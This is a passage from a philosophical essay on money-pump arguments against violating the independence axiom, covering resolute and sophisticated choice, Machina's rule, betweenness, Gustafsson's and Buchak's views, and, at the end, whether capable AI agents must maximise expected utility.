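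The sophisticated chooser can lose out even when nobody is trying to exploit it. In McClennen's own example, which Lotito works through, an agent prefers $2,400 for sure to a 33/34 chance of $2,500, but prefers a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The agent can enter a decision tree that gives it a 34% chance of choosing between $2,400 and the 33/34 chance of $2,500, and otherwise nothing. Or it can stay out and get $2,401 with probability 34% and $1 otherwise. A sophisticated chooser stays out, because it expects to take the $2,400 if it enters, and staying out pays a dollar more. A resolute chooser enters and takes the gamble if it gets the chance, so it has a 33% chance of $2,500, which both agents prefer to what the sophisticated chooser gets.

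Resoluteness also has a disadvantage: after E, the agent must give up A, worth 1, for B, worth 0.75. McClennen describes the agent as reaching "a cooperative arrangement between his present self and his relevant future selves". Other economists have modelled these selves as self-interested players in a game, which leads to sophisticated choice. Jaffray (1999), in *Rational Decision Making With Imprecise Probabilities*, doubts the comparison because parts of one mind cannot bluff each other or hide their intentions.

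Jaffray suggests a more limited kind of cooperation. The agent first discards dominated plans, such as those that leave it worse off in every state than another plan would. Each later self may then veto any remaining plan that would cost it more than a fixed amount compared with its best option. In the pump with an upfront payment, the first step rules out paying. Keeping B costs the later self 0.25, or $250,000. If the later self will accept that loss, the agent gets BpC. If it won't, it vetoes keeping B, and the agent refuses to pay and later swaps B for A.

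The trader earns nothing in either case, but the less cooperative agent ends up with ApC, worth 0.400, when it could have paid the fee and had a prospect worth 0.419. It avoids a sure loss by taking something it ranked lower at the start.

### Two reasons for keeping B

Lotito treats Machina's model as essentially equivalent to McClennen's, and Machina cites resolute choice as a forerunner. Both agents keep B in the running example, but for different reasons. Machina's agent now prefers B to A, given the risk it has run, while McClennen's agent sticks to its plan to keep B even though it would take A if it were choosing afresh.

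The difference between Machina's and McClennen's agents can affect what they choose. Suppose the agent holds BpC and expects no further offers. E occurs, and a stranger offers it A in exchange for B. Machina's agent refuses because it still counts the risk of C. McClennen's agent has made no plan about such an offer, so it has nothing to be resolute about and can take A.

In Hammond's example of the addictive drug, the positions are reversed. Resolute choice lets the person stop in time, but Machina's rule does not help, because the example involves a change of taste and no risk for the rule to count.

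### Betweenness

Machina's rule by itself puts no limit on how an agent may rank prospects. An agent with any ranking will follow its plans if it applies that ranking to whole prospects at every node. Gul and Lantto ask whether a principle weaker than separability would still rule out some preferences. They study agents that prefer better chances of better outcomes and always choose in trees according to one complete, transitive and continuous ranking of prospects.

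Gul and Lantto propose a principle called *weak consequentialism*. Suppose a prospect is among the best available at the start, and the agent later reaches a node where it can still get that prospect and has no options that weren't available at the start. Then choosing that prospect there must be acceptable. Machina had suggested that an agent might choose differently after a chance event because it was disappointed or elated. Gul and Lantto reply that neither feeling makes sense here, since the agent has lost nothing it wanted and gained no new option.

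For the agents they study, weak consequentialism is equivalent to *betweenness*:

If the agent is indifferent between X and Y, then it is indifferent between X and every mixture of X and Y.

To see why a mixture of two equally good prospects, X and Y, cannot be worse than either, suppose the agent can take X now or go to a chance node. The node leads with probability a to a choice between X and Y, and otherwise gives the agent Y. If X and Y are the best prospects available, taking X at the later choice must be acceptable. Going to the chance node and planning to take X if the choice arises yields XaY, so XaY must be as good as X.

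Nor can a mixture of X and Y be better than both. If one were, there would be a best mixture. Let M be that mixture or, if several are equally good, the one with the smallest probability of X, and call that probability a. Suppose the agent may take X at once or go to a chance node, which leads with probability a to a choice between X and M and otherwise gives Y. Planning to take X at the later choice yields M overall, so M is the best prospect available at the start. Weak consequentialism then implies that the agent may also take M at the later choice, so the plan to do that would have to be as good as M. But that plan gives X with probability a², which is smaller than a, contradicting the assumption that M has the smallest probability of X among the best mixtures.

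The mother violates betweenness because she prefers a coin toss to either certain outcome. If she could have given her daughter the treat without a toss, she also violates weak consequentialism, because she refuses a second toss that is just like the first.

Gul and Lantto show that betweenness is also equivalent to a condition that makes decision trees easier to solve. Suppose two plans for getting to work are both optimal: drive if it rains and cycle if it is sunny, or take the bus if it rains and walk if it is sunny. The condition implies that driving if it rains and walking if it is sunny is optimal too, so the agent can combine parts of its best plans without checking how they fit together.

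Betweenness is weaker than independence, but it does exclude the rank-dependent rule in the running example. Under that rule, $1M for sure and a 60% chance of $3M are both worth 1, while a fair coin toss between them is worth only 0.82. Another rule gives the same values to all four prospects in the example and satisfies betweenness. For prospects without losses, let

V(X) = (expected payout of X) / (P(something) + 3 × P(nothing)),

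with payouts in millions of dollars. A is again worth 1, B 0.75, BpC 0.429 and ApC 0.40. Mixing two prospects averages their numerators and denominators in the same proportions, so if two prospects have the same value, every mixture of them has that value too.

An agent can therefore have the preferences in the running example and satisfy weak consequentialism. If it chooses in a sophisticated way, it is still vulnerable to Gustafsson's pump, because weak consequentialism does not require it to keep B. The principle does not apply to the choice after E, since at the start the agent could get ApC or BpC but not A or B outright. To keep B without paying, the agent must take account of the risk it has run or follow the plan it made.

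## Whether the past can justify a choice, and what exploitation shows

After E has occurred, Machina's agent turns down A because of a past risk, and McClennen's agent does so because of a past plan. Gustafsson holds that neither a past risk nor a past plan can make it rational to turn down A. *Money-Pump Arguments* considers six accounts of what adopting a plan does to an agent, and argues that none rescues the preferences that violate independence.

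### Acting against a preference, or changing it

Suppose first that the plan leaves the agent's preferences unchanged. After E, the agent prefers A, worth 1, to B, worth 0.75, but takes B because that was the plan. Gustafsson objects that a final outcome describes everything the agent cares about, so the agent's preference for A already takes all of it into account and there is no further reason to choose B.

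A defender of McClennen can answer that the plan has benefited the agent, who would otherwise have paid the trader and been $10,000 poorer in every state. Gustafsson replies that this may be a good reason to adopt the plan, but it is no longer a reason to follow it. After E, the agent is choosing between B and A, not between B and B less a fee.

A person can benefit from being disposed to do something that is irrational when the time comes. A shopkeeper who would fight any robber, whatever the consequences, may never have to fight one, but that doesn't make it sensible to fight the robber who turns up. McClennen's defender must therefore also claim that an act is rational if it belongs to the plan that was best at the start. Gustafsson judges an act by what it achieves from the time of choice onward. The running example can't decide between these standards, because the supporters of each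 accept what it implies about the example.

Perhaps, then, making the plan changes what the agent wants, so that after E it prefers B. Gustafsson counts this as a victory for the money-pump argument. If an agent must acquire new preferences to escape exploitation, something seems to be wrong with the old ones. The tree should also show every option the agent has, so if the agent can change its preferences at the outset, the tree needs a branch for doing so. Changing them may take effort. If the agent would pay $15,000 to avoid that effort, it will pay the trader $10,000 instead.

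Machina's agent escapes this objection because it ranks whole prospects the same way before and after E. It has no second set of preferences to adopt, so the extra branch would represent nothing. Gustafsson can still ask why the agent takes B here when it would take A in a fresh tree, and whether it sees a difference between the two cases.

A plan might instead remove the agent's ability to do anything else. Gustafsson finds this implausible, since people can depart from their plans, and adds that the power to disable one's later choices would again be an extra option. McClennen's defender can agree. An agent that has to disable its later choices is protecting itself from them, as a sophisticated chooser does, and the trader in Gustafsson's pump sells this protection.

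On one of the remaining accounts, the agent has a second-order preference for being steadfast, but if that preference affects its choices, it belongs among the agent's overall preferences. On another, the agent keeps to its plans only when it doesn't prefer to depart from them. This doesn't help after E, when the agent does prefer A, though it would matter for Gustafsson's separate argument for completeness.

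### What belongs in an outcome

The last account treats keeping or breaking the plan as part of the outcome. After E, the agent chooses between B with its plan kept and A with its plan broken. It can prefer the first, and so keep B without acting against any preference or changing one.

Gustafsson replies that it is irrational to care about this for its own sake. Any reasons the agent had for making the plan no longer apply, and having made the plan is not itself a reason to keep it. A dislike of being money-pumped doesn't justify keeping it either, because that amounts to caring about a sunk cost. Nor can the dislike stop the agent from paying at the outset, before it has lost anything. Once the agent has refused to pay, nobody can pump it any more, so the dislike has no bearing on the choice after E and the agent takes A. The agent can foresee this at the outset, and should therefore treat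 the chance of keeping BpC for free as already lost.

People keep promises and return favours because of what happened in the past, and few would call that a fallacy. The term "sunk cost" is loaded because it implies that considering a past risk is one. Gustafsson has to claim that a risk the agent once ran, unlike a promise or a favour, cannot justify a choice. This is plausible for someone who cares only about money, since a past risk does not change what $1M will buy. But Machina's agent can agree that the money is worth the same and still take the risk into account. Forbidding this assumes separability, which is the point in dispute.

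Including the past in the outcomes protects the agent from the pump, but it also means the defender can no longer use the agent as a counterexample to independence. Let A\* be $1M received after running a risk of getting nothing, and let B\* be B faced after the same risk. The agent prefers B\* to A\*, and it prefers the mixture containing B\* to the mixture containing A\*, so its preferences satisfy the axiom.

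Any violation of independence can be removed by redescribing the outcomes in the same way. The philosopher Elliott Thornley defends the Allais preferences like this in a comment on *On The Independence Axiom* (Kendiukhov, 2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong. Thornley argues that getting nothing hurts more when one had a 99% chance of winning, so "nothing, with extra disappointment" is a different outcome from "nothing", and the preferences don't violate independence. Kendiukhov replies that if outcomes may include whatever context drove the choice, no behaviour could count as a violation, and that an axiom nobody can violate gives no guidance.

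A reader of the essay proposed separating disappointment from a real violation by giving the prizes to a charity, without the chooser ever finding out which one it received. Anyone who still has the Allais preferences then can't explain them by how it would feel to lose. But the test deals with only one redescription. A determined defender of the axiom could still say that the chooser cares whether the charity had been certain to get something.

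In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak describes the difficulty as a dilemma. If outcomes are described as finely as possible and their utilities are unrestricted, the same choices are compatible with many utility functions and with any probabilities. If the descriptions are coarse enough to prevent this, no consistent assignment of utilities can represent a violator as an expected-utility maximiser.

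The philosopher Richard Pettigrew found a consistent redescription that avoids this excess of freedom. Suppose an agent weights probabilities by r(p) = p² and faces a gamble that yields utilities of 3, 5 and 6 with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The agent values the gamble at 3 + 0.7² × 2 + 0.4² × 1 = 4.14. Pettigrew treats each outcome as "this prize in this gamble" and gives the three outcomes new utilities of 5.1, 5.5 and 2.4. Their ordinary expected value is also 4.14, so under this description the agent maximises expected utility.

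Buchak objects that the best prize ends up with the lowest utility. Worse, the new order depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Subtracting 5 from each original utility leaves the agent's preferences unchanged, but the new utilities become −3.4, 0 and 0.4, and the best prize then has the highest. If there is a fact about how the agent ranks these finer outcomes, Pettigrew's numbers do not represent it. They conflate how much the agent wants a prize with how much weight it gives to the worse possibilities.

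So the axiom needs some limit on redescription. *Money-Pump Arguments* counts two outcomes as the same if and only if a rational agent must be indifferent between them. Gustafsson acknowledges that restricting what agents may care about departs from a purely formal decision theory. The rule also cannot settle the dispute with Machina, because to apply it we must already know whether a rational agent may distinguish $1M after a risk from $1M without one.

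### Whether a sure loss shows irrational preferences

Separability, even if it holds, does not settle whether a sure loss discredits the preferences that led to it. Buchak defends risk-weighted expected utility, which applies the rank-dependent rule of the running example to an agent's own degrees of belief. The philosopher R. A. Briggs argues that agents who follow this theory choose dominated plans, which leave them worse off in every state than another plan would have.

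In Briggs's example, Rhoda weights probabilities by p². Suppose she values $5M at 2 and $1M at 1, which gives her the Allais preferences. Gamble 1, $1M for sure, is worth 1 to her, and Gamble 2 is worth 0.99² + 0.1² ≈ 0.990. Before she chooses between them, someone offers her a small bonus to learn whether she is in the 11% of cases where the gambles differ.

If she learns that she is, she will compare $1M with a 10/11 chance of $5M, which she values at (10/11)² × 2 ≈ 1.65, and take Gamble 2. If she learns that she is not, the two gambles pay the same. So accepting the offer amounts to choosing Gamble 2 plus the bonus. If the bonus is too small to make up the difference of 0.01, a sophisticated Rhoda refuses the offer, stays uninformed and takes Gamble 1. She would have done better in every state by accepting the offer and then taking Gamble 1 whatever she learned.

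Buchak agrees that it is irrational to choose a plan when a better one is available in every state, but denies that the better plan was available to Rhoda. There was no single time at which Rhoda could choose both to accept the bonus and to take Gamble 1 afterwards. Briggs replies that the plan was available anyway, because Rhoda could have taken each step when it came.

For Buchak, this depends on what an agent is. On one view, a person is a series of selves, each of which can influence the later ones but can't choose for them. Sophisticated choice makes sense on this view, but no self could have secured the better plan. On the other view, the agent is the whole person, who chooses courses of action that extend over time. The better plan is available to her, and she has no reason to treat her own later choices as fixed, so she should be resolute and carry the plan out. Briggs's objection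 requires combining sophisticated choice with the claim that the better plan was available, and Buchak sees no reason to do so.

Buchak shows what the first view implies by replacing the earlier and later Rhoda with two people who share her preferences. Each does the best she can given what the other will do, and they end up with a result both like less than another they could have reached. That is unfortunate, but on the standard view neither has acted irrationally.

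The comparison helps Rhoda less than it seems to. When rational people do badly together, it is usually because they want different things, but these two have the same preferences over prospects and differ only in that the second knows more. Two expected-utility maximisers with the same utilities and initial beliefs could not get into this position, because each would be glad to let the better-informed one choose. So Rhoda's trouble does come from the structure of her preferences, as Gustafsson says of agents who fall for his pump. But calling that structure irrational also requires accepting his premise that rational preferences never force an agent into irrationality.

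Rhoda forgoes a bonus rather than paying a fee, and Gustafsson treats this difference as important. A trader might offer an agent more and more money in an endless series of trades. The agent may stop at any point and keep what it has, but if it never stops, it must return everything and pay a little extra. Wherever it stops, it could have had more by stopping later. Anyone who likes money must therefore pass up a sure gain, so passing one up can't in itself be a sign of irrationality. But the agent never has to pay the trader, because it can always stop.

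In Rhoda's case, the difference is mostly in how the bonus is counted. If she receives the bonus first and can return it to avoid learning the information, she will pay to stay uninformed, even though her options and their results are the same as before. The endless series is special because it has no best plan, whereas Rhoda's problem has one that she doesn't follow.

### Evaluating a whole life

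A resolute Rhoda takes the bonus and keeps to Gamble 1, so Buchak can answer Briggs by recommending resolute choice. Johanna Thoma (2019), in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, argues that this leaves little difference between what risk-weighted theory and expected utility theory recommend. An agent that evaluates courses of action as wholes has no obvious reason to consider only one decision tree at a time. It will face many risky choices in its life, and good and bad luck tend to cancel out over a long series. Maximising expected utility in each small choice therefore carries little risk overall, so even an agent that dislikes risk will approve of that policy.

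The agent in the running example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose it must choose between A and B several times, the gambles are independent, and it applies its rule to the total.

| Number of choices | Value of always taking A, in $M | Value of always taking B, in $M |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.99 |
| 4 | 4 | 4.23 |
| 10 | 10 | 12.1 |
| 100 | 100 | about 141 |

With four or more choices, the agent would rather take B every time than A every time, as would someone who maximised expected winnings. If it considers each choice separately, it takes A every time. But then its attitude to risk depends on how it divides its life into decision problems, and Thoma argues that the theory no longer describes a steady disposition towards risk.

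The argument assumes that gains add up. Stuart Armstrong published a similar result on LessWrong in 2009. Kendiukhov objects to that result on the grounds that wealth often compounds, in which case its average growth rate is what matters in the long run. But when each gamble multiplies the agent's wealth, maximising that rate is the same as maximising the expected logarithm of wealth, so the agent still behaves as an expected-utility maximiser, with a different utility function.

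Thoma's argument is weaker when one choice is too large for the rest of the agent's life to offset. For most people, a choice between $1M for certain and an even chance of $3M is that large. In such cases, an agent that evaluates its life as a whole can still violate independence, and it still needs resolute choice or Machina's rule to avoid Gustafsson's pump.

### AI agents

Some writers on AI risk expect a highly capable AI to maximise expected utility because others could otherwise exploit it. In an essay published on 8 March 2026, Kendiukhov replies, along McClennen's lines, that an agent can violate independence safely by sticking to its plans. The essay originally added that sophisticated violators are safe too. Thornley pointed out that they are not, on the usual definition of a money pump. Kendiukhov conceded this in a note and now claims immunity only for resolute choosers. Thornley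 also raised Gustafsson's objection that such choosers must either act against their preferences or change them. Kendiukhov answered that the agent does neither, because its preference was about the whole course of events from the start. This is in effect Machina's answer, and its success depends on whether rejecting separability is justified.

Scott Garrabrant, who studies the theory of rational agents, had gone further in 2022 in a reply to the LessWrong question *Why the focus on expected utility maximisers*. As far as Garrabrant knows, every argument for expected utility assumes that once an agent observes something, it stops caring about the possibilities in which it would have observed something else. An "updateless" agent keeps caring about them, so these arguments give it no reason to satisfy independence. In *Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational*, Garrabrant rejects the axiom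 and allows an agent to prefer a lottery to every one of its possible outcomes, as Machina's mother does. Garrabrant doesn't expect current training methods to produce updateless systems, but thinks that an AI able to inspect and modify itself might become one. Such an AI could still satisfy independence, since it could rank its policies by expected utility. Even if it violated the axiom, Thoma's argument suggests that it would act much like an expected-utility maximiser if it made many small, independent choices under a single policy.
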